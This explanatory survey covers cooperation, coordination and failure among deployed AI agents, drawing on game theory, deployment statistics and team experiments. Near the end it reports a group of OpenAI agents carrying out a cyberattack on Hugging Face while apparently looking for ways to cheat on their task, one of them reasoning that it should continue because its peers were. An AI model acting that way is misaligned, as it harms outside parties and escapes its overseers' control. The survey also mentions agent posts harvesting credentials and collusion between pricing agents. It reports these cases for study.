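# Cooperation and Coordination Among Deployed AI Agents

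## What it means for AI agents to cooperate, and where they meet today

An AI agent is a software system that uses a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, to carry out a task over many steps. Companies run agents to write code, answer customers and process documents. Agents now work on the same codebases, wait in the same queues and trade in the same markets, so the outcome depends on how their actions fit together as well as on how capable each one is. Researchers study such groups using ideas from computer science, economics and game theory (the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose), and much of the field's vocabulary is older than language models.

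### Agents, principals and teams

An agent differs from a plain chatbot in that it runs in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through software tools, observes the result, and then starts again. The report uses "plan" for output that would count as planning if a person produced it, without claiming that human-like thought lies behind it. Two layers of ordinary software surround the model. The harness runs the loop, turns the model's text into actions and can pause for human approval. The scaffold supplies tools, files and memory.

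An agent's tools limit what it can do. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes between tools for perception, such as web search, reasoning, such as data analysis, and action, such as sending an email or a payment. An agent that can only search may report the wrong flight time, but one that can also make payments can buy the wrong ticket.

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Reid and colleagues define a multi-agent system as two or more agents, where one can affect what another does or knows. This definition includes systems that nobody designed. For example, the assistants of two employees become a system once both edit the same calendar. The definition also covers copies, so if a company starts fifty instances of one agent, each has its own working memory and counts separately.

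In some groups of agents, an orchestrator splits a job into parts and hands them to subagents, which do the work and report back. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) lists early products that run several instances of one model, including Claude Research, Grok 4 Heavy and the coding tool Claude Code, which delegates subtasks to subagents. Other groups consist of peer agents with no fixed hierarchy. An engineer at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, built an early research prototype in which peer agents shared a code repository. Each agent claimed a task by placing a lock on it, and no orchestrator assigned the work.

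According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), current agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, sending it a clear request and getting back a clear result. They do much worse with long-lived peers that have their own goals.

Agents may or may not share a principal, however they are organized. Fifty peers may all work for one company, and two agents exchanging messages may work for opponents. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) identifies two things that change when principals differ. First, each agent holds information and authority that the other cannot inspect. A law firm's agent, for example, cannot hand privileged documents to another firm. Second, the principals' interests may diverge, so a seller's agent may have reason to withhold or misstate what it has on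 file.

### Coordination, cooperation and collusion

Coordination means fitting actions together. Drivers coordinate when they all keep to the same side of the road. Which side they choose hardly matters, and no driver gains by switching alone. Cooperation means acting for joint gain where selfish action would benefit the individual more. Flatmates cooperate when each of them cleans the shared kitchen, although any one of them would be better off leaving it to the rest. Collusion is cooperation that harms outsiders or breaks the rules the principals set. Two petrol stations collude when they agree to keep prices high, which benefits both stations but makes their customers pay more.

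Game theory defines the difference between coordination and cooperation precisely by giving each agent a numerical payoff for every outcome. Suppose two companies each run an agent that sends requests to the same data service, which slows down under load. Each agent can keep to a modest rate (cooperate) or flood the service (defect). In each cell of the table below, the first number is agent A's payoff and the second is agent B's.

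| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. If B cooperates, A earns 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A earns more by defecting in either case, so the same is true when A is unsure what B will do. If B cooperates with probability *p*, A earns an average of 3*p* by cooperating and 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, by defecting. The difference is 1 + *p*, which is positive for every possible *p*.

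The same reasoning applies to B, so both defect and each earns 1. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. An agent that switches alone from mutual defection drops from 1 to 0, while in each of the other three outcomes at least one agent gains by switching. Yet both agents would earn 3 if they cooperated. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by defecting but all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate.

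Different payoffs create a pure coordination game, in which two agents each pick left or right and earn 3 each if they match and 0 each if they do not. Left-left and right-right are both Nash equilibria, and an agent should pick left if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so. The only difficulty is guessing what the other will do, and a message can remove it. As Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, one agent can announce its choice and the others can follow, since the leader has no incentive to lie and the followers have none to deviate.

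The same announcement helps little in the prisoner's dilemma, because an agent that has promised to cooperate still earns more by defecting, and so does the agent that believed the promise. Cooperation needs something more, such as a contract that penalizes defection, or repeated dealings in which an agent's conduct affects how others treat it later.

The table also fits the petrol stations if "cooperate" means keeping the price high and "defect" means undercutting the neighbour. The sellers would still prefer to get 3 each, but the customers, who are not in the table, are better off when the sellers get only 1 each. So a designer cannot tell from the agents' payoffs alone whether their cooperation is desirable, and must also consider who is affected outside the game.

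Unlike most human players, two AI agents may be near-copies of each other, because they can run on the same model. Some decision theorists, whose work Hammond and colleagues review, argue that an agent facing a near-copy should treat its own choice as evidence of the copy's choice. If the other agent makes the same choice with probability *q*, cooperation earns 3*q* on average and defection earns *q* + 5(1 − *q*), so cooperation earns more when *q* exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. Causal decision theorists argue instead that one agent's choice does not cause the other's, so the original argument for defection still holds. Similarity has not reliably produced cooperation in experiments. When Anthropic had its agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk to one another, they all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, which sharply cut their rewards.

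### Three ways for a group to fail

Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, divide the failures of multi-agent systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, based on whether people want the agents to cooperate and how much the agents' objectives overlap.

Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same objective but fail to align their actions. To demonstrate this, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. The specialised pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The models are old and the researchers deliberately gave them conflicting rules, so the results do not indicate how often real systems will fail. The experiment does show that two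 agents can obstruct each other even when each follows its own rules competently.

In conflict, the agents' objectives differ but overlap, and the agents miss an outcome that would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Economists say the actual outcome falls short of the Pareto frontier. Conflict in this sense includes overfishing a lake as well as war. Mutual defection in the table above counts as conflict because both agents could have had 3. A lone defection, with payoffs of 5 and 0, does not count because any change would leave the defector worse off. Identifying whether one agent is exploiting another therefore requires a separate test. Hammond and colleagues cite GovSim as an example of conflict. In this benchmark, groups of language models share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The 2024 study tested 15 models, and even the most advanced kept the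 resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs.

Collusion is unwanted cooperation, and it is usually studied in markets. After many German petrol stations adopted adaptive pricing software from 2017, margins rose by 28% where two stations competed and by 9% across all areas with more than one station. Economists inferred collusion from these increases. The case shows that automated sellers can end up with higher prices, but the software was much simpler than a language model, so today's agents may behave differently.

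Hammond and colleagues expect one of the three failures, miscoordination, to become rarer as models get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, because these arise from a tension between what the agents pursue and what people want from the group, and a more capable agent may pursue its objective more effectively.

### Who sets the rules

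How much anyone can do about a failure depends on who has authority over the agents involved. Reid and colleagues sort interactions into three governance tiers, based on the pair of agents with the least governance in common.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent in the system and can change or stop any of them. An internal help desk whose agents sort and resolve tickets is one example. The organisation trusts the agents because it knows where they came from.

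In *federated governance*, several organisations bring agents into a shared environment and accept common rules. The participants may negotiate these rules themselves, or a marketplace may impose them as a condition of entry. Each organisation still controls its own agents but can no longer inspect or correct the others' agents, so trust depends on the shared rules.

In *open environments*, no central authority binds the parties. An agent that deals with strangers on the public internet may not know whom a counterparty represents, or whether it is an agent at all. Reid and colleagues recommend treating every counterparty there as a possible adversary, even if it seems cooperative. With each tier, the deploying organisation holds fewer of the available controls.

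The tiers describe authority, which does not determine whether agents' interests agree. Two assistants inside one company can compete for the same meeting room on behalf of different managers, while agents from rival banks may both aim to catch a fraudster. For this reason, Reid and colleagues use "organisation" to mean any unit with its own authority, down to a single team.

An organisation can also misjudge its tier. Reid and colleagues hold that a company enters a tier through its own deployment decisions, but they warn about a case that fits this rule poorly. A company may build a service agent for human customers and treat it as an internal system. If a customer then sends their own agent to the chat window, the company's agent is dealing with an independently governed agent, and the company is exposed to failures it did not plan for.

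### What organisations have deployed by late 2026

Official statistics cover AI of every kind, so they are only a loose upper bound on firms' use of agents. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the U.S. Census Bureau, finds that 18% of American firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by employment, the share was 32%, because large firms use AI more. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts overall use at between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. In these figures, a shop that drafts advertisements with a chatbot and a bank with hundreds of agents both count as AI users. Even general AI use is hard to measure. The Federal Reserve (2026) cites a review of 16 surveys whose estimates of work-related AI use in mid-2024 ranged from about 5% to 40%.

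Stein's study gives more direct evidence about agents. It covers 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to outside software. Tools for software development and other IT work made up 67% of the tools and 90% of downloads. Over the same 16 months, action tools grew from 27% to 65% of estimated use, so agents appear to be making more changes rather than only reading data. Downloads are only a proxy for use, because Stein could not see whether any agent called a downloaded tool. The study also leaves out tools that companies build and keep private.

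Other evidence also points to a concentration in programming. Economic researchers at Anthropic report that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity more than doubled after late 2025, and that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. The second figure covers only Claude Code users and was measured by Anthropic, which sells the product.

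*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how organisations set up their agents. The researchers surveyed the builders of 86 systems in production or pilot use and interviewed 20 teams. Of the surveyed systems, 92.5% served human users and about 8% served other software. About 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 16 of the 20 interviewed teams had fixed the sequence of work in advance. More than half of the systems combined several models, but that alone does not make a system multi-agent, since a single agent may pass easy subtasks to a cheaper model. The researchers collected their data between April and November 2025, largely through their own professional networks, and they caution against treating the percentages as estimates of how common each practice is. The limits on autonomy in particular may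 have loosened in the year since.

The Gradient Institute's snapshot from mid-2026 is more recent and less systematic. Reid and colleagues consulted people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and their acknowledgements name ten. They found that organisations own many agents but that "multi-agent coordination by design is rare". The main exception is coding tools, which routinely start subagents to work in parallel. A customer-service system may have a router agent that passes each query to a specialist agent, but usually only one agent is active at a time and the specialist receives the whole conversation, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. In August 2026, Anthropic researchers also described true multi-agent systems as still in their infancy. So where agents do work together, they mostly work for one principal, often under an orchestrator.

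Agents acting for different principals have begun to meet, though in many commercial cases only one side uses an agent. Reid and colleagues describe Pactum's agents, which negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within preset limits, and HappyRobot's agents, which negotiate freight rates for firms such as DHL. The suppliers and most of the carriers still negotiate through people. Payment networks have gone further towards letting agents deal with businesses directly. Since January 2026, some Australian cardholders have been able to authorise an agent to complete purchases through Mastercard, and the merchant and banks can see that an agent is paying. Programmers who contribute to the same open-source project increasingly bring their own coding agents, and consumers' personal agents have begun using customer-service systems built for people.

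None of these examples shows how often agents of different principals deal with one another. The *2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely deployed agents, including how they interact with other systems, but it covers a few products in detail and doesn't track encounters between agents. Shekkizhar and colleagues analysed more than 2,500 runs in which agents for separate principals worked together or bargained, but all of them were staged in isolated test environments.

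Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, provides a rare public record of agents interacting. *When Agents Talk* (2026) examines 228,684 posts from the site and classifies 18.28% of them as toxic, manipulative or malicious. Some were attempts to harvest passwords and other credentials, and some gave instructions for running commands on the reader's own machine. Such posts often appeared in the mainstream communities where agents discussed their ordinary work. The study leaves to future research how many agents acted on what they read.

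## Choosing between one agent, a managed team and a group of peers

A company can give a job to a single AI agent, to an orchestrator with subagents, or to a group of peers. A single agent is the simplest to set up and keeps everything it has learned in one working memory. A team can follow several leads at once and check its own work, but each member has only the information it has read or received in messages. The choice depends on whether the task can be split, whether the parts depend on one another, who merges the results, and how much overhead communication adds.

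Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared the options directly in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of test tasks, 260 combinations in all, with the same prompts and tools throughout. Every arrangement had the same cap on its total number of steps, so each member of a team could take fewer steps than an agent working alone. Kim and colleagues also tested two other arrangements. A mixed team has an orchestrator but lets subagents message one another. Independent agents never communicate, and a program simply joins their answers.

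| Arrangement | Average success, all tasks | Reasoning turns per task | Success on financial analysis | Success on Minecraft planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 34.9% | 56.8% |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 11.4 | about 55% | 17.0% |
| Peer group | 47.7% | 26.1 | 60.9% | 33.2% |
| Managed team | 46.3% | 27.7 | 63.1% | 28.2% |
| Mixed team | 45.2% | 44.3 | 60.4% | 34.6% |

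### Whether the task can be split

Whether a team does better than a single agent depends on the task, as the last two columns show. On financial analysis, the managed team scored 81% higher than the single agent. On Minecraft planning, where an agent has to craft objects in the right order, every kind of team scored lower than the single agent, by between 39% and 70%. The averages hide these differences because they are similar for every arrangement except independent agents, which do badly.

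Records of the runs show the reason for the difference. A single agent answering a question about a merger searched the news, then company filings, and ran out of steps before it had done enough research. In the managed team, one subagent read regulatory news, another read the filings and a third assessed the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combined their reports. A single agent crafting a stone wall in Minecraft looked up the recipe, put the blocks in place and crafted the wall in three turns. The managed team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, a second to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. But the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did any necessary work.

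The two task sets differ in how many steps can start at once. Difficulty does not explain the gap, since Kim and colleagues gave both sets almost the same complexity score (0.41 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1). Before building anything, a designer can check how many steps of a job can start at once by listing them and marking those that need no other step's output.

A team also helps less when a single agent already does well. Kim and colleagues fitted an equation to their results in which the effect of adding agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236*P*, where *P* is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect is zero at *P* = 0.17, a success rate of about 45%, and negative above that. On two of the task sets, the 45% rule held in 15 of 16 cases. But it is only a rule of thumb, since OpenAI's models scored 46.5% alone on financial analysis, just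 above the threshold, and managed teams of the same models scored 79%. The equation is also based on six kinds of task and on models from 2025 or earlier. Single agents have become more capable since then, which leaves teams less room to improve on them, but newer models also coordinate differently.

### Whether the parts depend on one another

Searching software for security flaws is easy to divide among agents, because missing a flaw in one file does not spoil the search in another. In August 2026, Anthropic used this task to compare two ways of organising agents. In the standard approach, the researchers assigned each agent a part of the code to search independently. In the alternative, 45 agents received the same prompt to search 15 open-source projects. Each had its own virtual machine, and all shared a forum. They chose where to look and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate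 arbiter agent decided whether each finding was new and valid.

Using the model Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating group found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes, and the usual basis for pricing), while the independent agents found 21 with 6.5 million. The group used about 102,000 tokens per finding and the independent agents about 310,000, so the group looks three times as efficient.

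This ratio is misleading because the two arrangements did not search the same area. Roughly half of the group's findings lay outside the core directories where Anthropic had told the independent agents to look. Counting only the roughly 133 flaws inside those directories, the group's token use rises to around 203,000 per finding. That figure still includes tokens the group used elsewhere, so the group may have kept some advantage within the core directories. But the independent agents' figure is based on only 21 findings, and Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable when only the core directories are considered. Much of the group's apparent efficiency came from its freedom to search wherever flaws were easiest to find. A fairer test would give independent agents the same freedom.

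Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, and Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary. But adding the independent run to the group's would have raised the total only from 266 to 275, while using 24% more tokens. Assigned searching is still useful, since the group missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found in their assigned code. The choice of model also mattered a lot, as a group running on Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

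Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, discuss an argument by Ao and colleagues that a team usually gets more context, tool calls or text to work with than the single agent it is compared to, so a gain may come from extra information rather than better organisation. To control for this, they kept the model, tools and prompt template the same, switched off web search, and tested five arrangements on 100 forecasting questions. Two arrangements gave the best accuracy for their cost, but no difference between any pair of arrangements was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so any effect of organisation was too small to establish with 100 questions.

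The work of building a large program is harder to split among agents, because a change to one file can break another. In an Anthropic experiment, each group of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game for the web. Every agent had its own virtual machine, and each group shared a forum and a code repository. Under one prompt, the agents were instructed only to form teams and work together. Another prompt specified the teams, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. Under a third, one agent was the chief executive and the others had to take assignments from it. The prompts made little difference. Under all three, the games were bad because they did not run at human speed and had inscrutable interfaces.

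How agents worked together still varied greatly between models. Anthropic first measured the share of pull requests (proposed code changes) that agents merged into the main version of the game. For the two oldest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, this share fell steeply as groups grew. In groups of 80, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively but merged few. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

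The second measure, code sharing, shows how much agents work on the same files. For one agent and one file, it is the proportion of the file that other agents wrote. An agent's score is an average across files, with more weight on files where it wrote more of the code. Suppose an agent wrote 90 lines of one 100-line file and 10 lines of another of the same length. It scores 0.1 on the first file and 0.9 on the second, so its weighted average is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. A score near zero means the agent worked almost entirely on its own files.

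Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their pull requests, but the median agent shared very little code. They avoided conflicts by hardly working together. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, combined a high merge rate with relatively high code sharing. A high merge rate can therefore reflect either good teamwork or mutual avoidance. Avoidance is sensible when the work divides into separate files, and a designer may even want to impose it. Neither merge rate nor code sharing measures quality, and Sonnet 5's agents did not produce a good game either.

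Whether adding agents makes success more likely depends on how many of them have to succeed. Suppose each of *n* agents succeeds independently with probability *p*. If one success is enough, the group succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which rises with every agent added. If all *n* have to succeed, the probability is *p*ⁿ, which falls. With 80 agents that are each 99% reliable, all of them succeed only about 45% of the time. Real agents are less independent than this, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

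### Who merges the results

The agents' work has to be combined into one result, and how this was done explains much of the poor record of independent agents in Kim and colleagues' experiments. The program that joined their answers did not compare them, so each agent's mistakes went straight into the final output. In managed teams, an orchestrator could check one subagent's work against another's. In 24.1% of cases, independent agents left out relevant facts they had already established, compared with 8.3% for managed teams. The rate of logical contradictions was 16.8% for independent agents and 9.1% for managed teams. Peer groups, whose members challenged one another in debate rounds, came in between on both measures.

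Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2 and managed teams by a factor of 4.4. These figures use each run's token records to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how much more often teams fail. Independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks on average, 1.18 times the 53.4% rate for single agents. Managed teams failed almost exactly as often as single agents.

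An orchestrator need not be the strongest model in the team. In a smaller test on web research, Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models from the same company, and managed teams did better with strong subagents than with a strong orchestrator. Putting an agent in charge through prompts alone may achieve little. In the game experiment, agents had instructions to take assignments from a chief executive, but this did not noticeably improve the result. In Kim and colleagues' managed teams, by contrast, the software passed every subagent's output through the orchestrator.

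Merging agents' work is easiest when a computer can check the final result. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that in September 2026, a group of 10,000 OpenAI agents found that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". The agents worked largely autonomously for 88 hours, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. According to OpenAI figures given in noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, the effort used 130 billion output tokens, or 13 million per agent, and writing the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, took another 17 hours. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

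This result shows that very large teams can work. Mathematics suits them unusually well, because thousands of failed attempts cost money but do not damage a proof that passes Lean's check. Most commercial work has no equivalent of Lean. For example, no program can verify that a game is fun, even if a test suite shows that it runs. One success also doesn't show how many of the 10,000 agents the proof needed, or whether fewer agents with more time would have found it. OpenAI was also using an internal model significantly more capable than its public ones.

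### What the communication costs

If every agent in a group of *n* can message every other, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible links, which is 28 for eight agents and 496 for 32. If all messages go through a coordinator instead, the number of links grows only in proportion to the number of agents. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) tested the effect of adding agents by having groups of 1 to 32 build web applications such as a shop and a library catalogue. Groups of about eight, which they call the empirical optimum, used the fewest tokens per agent.

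The total number of tokens kept rising with group size, and the customer pays for the total. If one agent needs 100,000 tokens to build an application and eight agents need 50,000 each, the cost per agent halves but the bill quadruples. Extra agents are worth paying for only if they finish sooner or produce something better, and tokens per agent don't measure speed or quality. When Wu and colleagues organised agents in specialist roles under a coordinator, the system used about as many tokens as other multi-agent designs and produced work of competitive quality, but it took longer.

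Kim and colleagues also found that a managed team needed almost four times as many reasoning turns as a single agent, and a mixed team more than six times as many. Per token, the single agent succeeded 2.8 times as often as a peer group, 3.1 times as often as a managed team and 5 times as often as a mixed team. The number of turns grew roughly with the 1.7th power of the number of agents, so doubling a group about tripled its turns. A firm might gladly accept the extra computation for financial analysis, where the success rate nearly doubled, but it makes little sense for tasks on which the success rate barely changed.

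### The collaboration tax

Communication can also make the answer worse. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures this loss with 32 puzzles that one agent can usually solve alone. It splits each puzzle between two copies of the same model so that neither has enough information to solve it alone. In a maze, for example, each agent sees about half of the cells, and the two have to agree on a route by exchanging messages. The collaboration tax is the average score of one agent with the whole puzzle minus the average score of the pair, each over 50 runs.

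Across 11 models, pairs scored 28% lower on average than a single agent. The drop was 44% on spatial puzzles such as mazes, 24% on puzzles about relationships such as family trees, and 15% on constraint puzzles such as scheduling meetings. Every model had the largest drop on spatial puzzles and the smallest on constraint puzzles, and stronger models had smaller drops.

Combining two partial views is harder than reading one complete view, so communication might not explain the whole loss. To separate the two effects, Sun and colleagues also gave both halves to a single agent. On spatial puzzles, one agent scored 0.748 with the complete puzzle and 0.699 with the two halves, while a pair scored only 0.426. Combining the views therefore lowered the score by 0.049, and working through a partner lowered it by another 0.273, or 85% of the total loss. That share was 86% for relationship puzzles and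 80% for constraint puzzles.

Sun and colleagues then examined where conversations went wrong and identified four stages: grounding, querying, integration and re-derivation. Grounding fails when an agent states something that neither half of the puzzle contains. On one street map, an agent swapped rows and columns, so it reported walls in the wrong places, and the pair planned its route around them. Querying fails when neither agent asks the other for a specific missing fact. Integration fails when the pair settles on an answer without writing down what the two halves show together. In re-derivation, the agent receiving an answer works it out again before accepting it. In one maze, an agent drew a combined map with a wall in a certain cell, proposed a route through that cell and ended the conversation in the same message, so its partner had no chance to object.

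About two thirds of failed runs went wrong at two or more stages. Another 13% showed none of the four faults, so the list is incomplete.

Because these are faults of conversation, instructions can partly correct them. Sun and colleagues told the agents to cite the source of each claim, ask their partner a specific question, write out the combined facts before proposing an answer, and recompute a proposed answer before accepting it. These instructions recovered about 38% of the loss, give or take 14 percentage points. The average conversation fell from 18.2 to 15.9 turns but contained 43% more text. The most useful instruction varied with the task. Dropping the recomputing rule did the most harm on spatial puzzles, dropping the citation rule on relationship puzzles, and dropping the question rule on constraint puzzles.

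The experiments covered only pairs of agents and artificial puzzles, and most of the models are now old. Even in these experiments, working in pairs did not always lower performance. On constraint puzzles, pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and pairs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly better than one agent alone. In mixed pairs, a strong partner made up for much of a weak one's shortcomings. Two copies of Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87, two copies of the much weaker GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.35, and one of each scored 0.73.

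The main lesson for a designer is to divide information among agents only when necessary. Sun and colleagues split puzzles that a single agent could have seen whole. A company that can give one agent all the relevant material avoids the loss from splitting it. It has to accept some loss when the material is too large for one agent, or when different principals hold parts of it and won't share them.

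### What catalogues of failures add

Earlier research collected failures more than it measured their effects. The best-known catalogue is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) published in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They developed it from 150 records of agents at work, then used a language model to label more than 1,600 records from seven software frameworks. MAST divides 14 kinds of failure into three groups. The first group comes from the way the system is specified, as when an agent disobeys the task description or repeats a step. The second arises between agents, as when one ignores another's input or fails to ask for clarification. The third consists of missing or inadequate checks on the result.

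Nechepurenko and Shuvalov report that 79% of the failures came from specification and coordination rather than the underlying model's limits. They also cite failure rates of 41% to 87%, which they describe as "in production". But the records came from frameworks such as MetaGPT and ChatDev working on coding, mathematics and general-purpose tasks, so they cannot show how often companies' own systems fail. The frameworks also ran on models that are now several generations old.

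MAST, a taxonomy of 14 kinds of failure, assumes that agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. Shekkizhar and colleagues compared it with the failures they saw among agents with separate principals. Three of the 14 kinds, including repeated steps and lost conversation history, had no equivalent among these agents because each kept its own context. Failing to ask for clarification was a more serious problem than in MAST's setting. Some failures were new, such as an agent never discovering that the agent it was working with could do what it needed.

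*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) covers a larger collection of 3,211 failed runs and attributes the failures more to problems with repair, verification and agreement than to isolated initial errors. In a third of the runs, the group settled on an earlier answer and did not recover. Contributions that added little were over three times as common in failed runs with seven agents as in the comparison runs. These results fit Sun and colleagues' finding that agents often accept an answer they receive without recomputing it.

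Researchers have also built tools meant to identify the agent and step responsible for each failure. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes several, including AgenTracer, a model trained on records in which researchers had planted faults. Locating the cause is difficult because a team can finish normally and still give a wrong answer. In *MAESTRO* (2026), language models judging the same final answers against the same correct solutions sometimes disagreed about why a run had failed. Percentages from automatically labelled failure catalogues therefore depend partly on the judge. A designer can use the categories as a checklist, but should read a sample of the team's own records before deciding what to fix.

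### Pooling what the agents know

A team may also fail to use what its members know, even when nobody makes a mistake. Psychologists study this in human groups using "hidden profile" tasks. Suppose four interviewers are choosing between two job candidates. All four know the same two points in favour of Ann, and each also knows a different point in favour of Ben. Each interviewer knows two points for Ann and only one for Ben, so each leans towards Ann. Together, though, they know four points for Ben and two for Ann. The group chooses correctly only if its members mention what they alone know and the others take it seriously.

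Anthropic gave groups of four agents tasks of this kind, with decisions about hiring, investment and property. In each of 400 episodes per model, the agents discussed the options and then voted. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 gave the better option a majority in about 85% of episodes, compared with only 17% to 36% for groups running on the other models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Most groups did worse than a single coin toss, which would have been right half the time, because the facts they shared pointed to the wrong option.

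Listening more readily to a lone voice would help here, but it is dangerous when that voice is lying. In a separate Anthropic test, a listening agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a situation it could not observe. It relied on four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate about things that affected the decision. The scouts' reports partly overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report, but nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable. As the lying rate increased, the accuracy of Sonnet models on the routing task fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85.

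A fix for either problem can make the other worse. A prompt telling agents to distrust claims made by only one source would protect the listener from the lying scout, but in the hiring example it would also lead the group to dismiss every point in Ben's favour, since only one agent can vouch for each. A prompt telling agents to give weight to lone dissenters would help Ben's case but also make the listener more likely to believe the scout. This trade-off arises when agents become more or less trusting in general. Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so a model can improve at one without getting worse at the other.

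A more selective rule would distinguish a claim that nobody can confirm from one that other reports contradict. In the lying test, Anthropic used a simple version as a benchmark, which ignores a scout once its reports have contradicted those of two others. Such a rule would not discard the points for Ben, since no other interviewer has evidence against them. A designer could also tell each agent to list the facts only it holds before anyone votes. Anthropic did not test this combination, and it would not stop a liar who invents facts that nobody else can check. People handle that case with institutions outside the conversation, such as reputations that a liar can lose and courts that discount testimony from interested parties. Anthropic's researchers note that agents do not yet have equivalents.

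## Preventing clashes over shared resources and conflicting instructions

Agents that divide a job well can still clash over what they share, such as a queue, a budget or a server. Some clashes happen because the agents are so similar that they all try to use the same resource at once, and others because their users want incompatible results. People in offices have both problems, but copies of one model behave more uniformly than people and can repeat an action dozens of times a second.

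### Why copies of one model act alike

A language model gives each possible next piece of text a probability, and the software around it picks one. Copies of a model compute the same probabilities from the same input, so agents with similar instructions often make the same choice even if they never communicate. If a model picks a certain name 60% of the time, about 18 of 30 copies will use it. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 30 agents started at the same moment, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in a code repository) named "mvp-game-loop".

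Agents also make similar choices when the task leaves them almost complete freedom. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in different runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked another group to build something impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that compiles itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another. The simultaneous defections in Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma fit the same pattern, and copies that sell the same product can end up matching prices.

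Similar agents can all make the same error at once. Suppose a company runs 50 agents, each with a 2% chance of misreading a certain instruction. If their errors are independent, one agent gets it wrong on average, and the chance that ten or more do is below one in ten million. If all 50 always make the same error together, the average is still one, but there is a 2% chance that every agent fails and a 98% chance that none does. A reviewer agent running on the same model may then approve the mistake. Real groups fall between these extremes. Anthropic expects agents in everyday use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different contexts and won't all run on Claude, but still much less than people do.

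In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes two ways many copies of an AI could start to misbehave together. One agent can pass an idea to others, or they can all encounter the same trigger in a shared environment, such as a file in a company's main code repository. When a group of OpenAI agents carried out a cyberattack on the company Hugging Face, one agent reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. Anderson cautions that it is unclear how strongly the agents influenced each other, since those that found the others' messages were probably already looking for ways to cheat on their task.

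### Deadlock

Agents that act alike can also block one another. The standard example is the dining philosophers problem, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra posed in 1965. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left, each holds one fork and waits forever for the other. Software agents can get stuck in the same way if each locks one file and waits for a file that another has locked.

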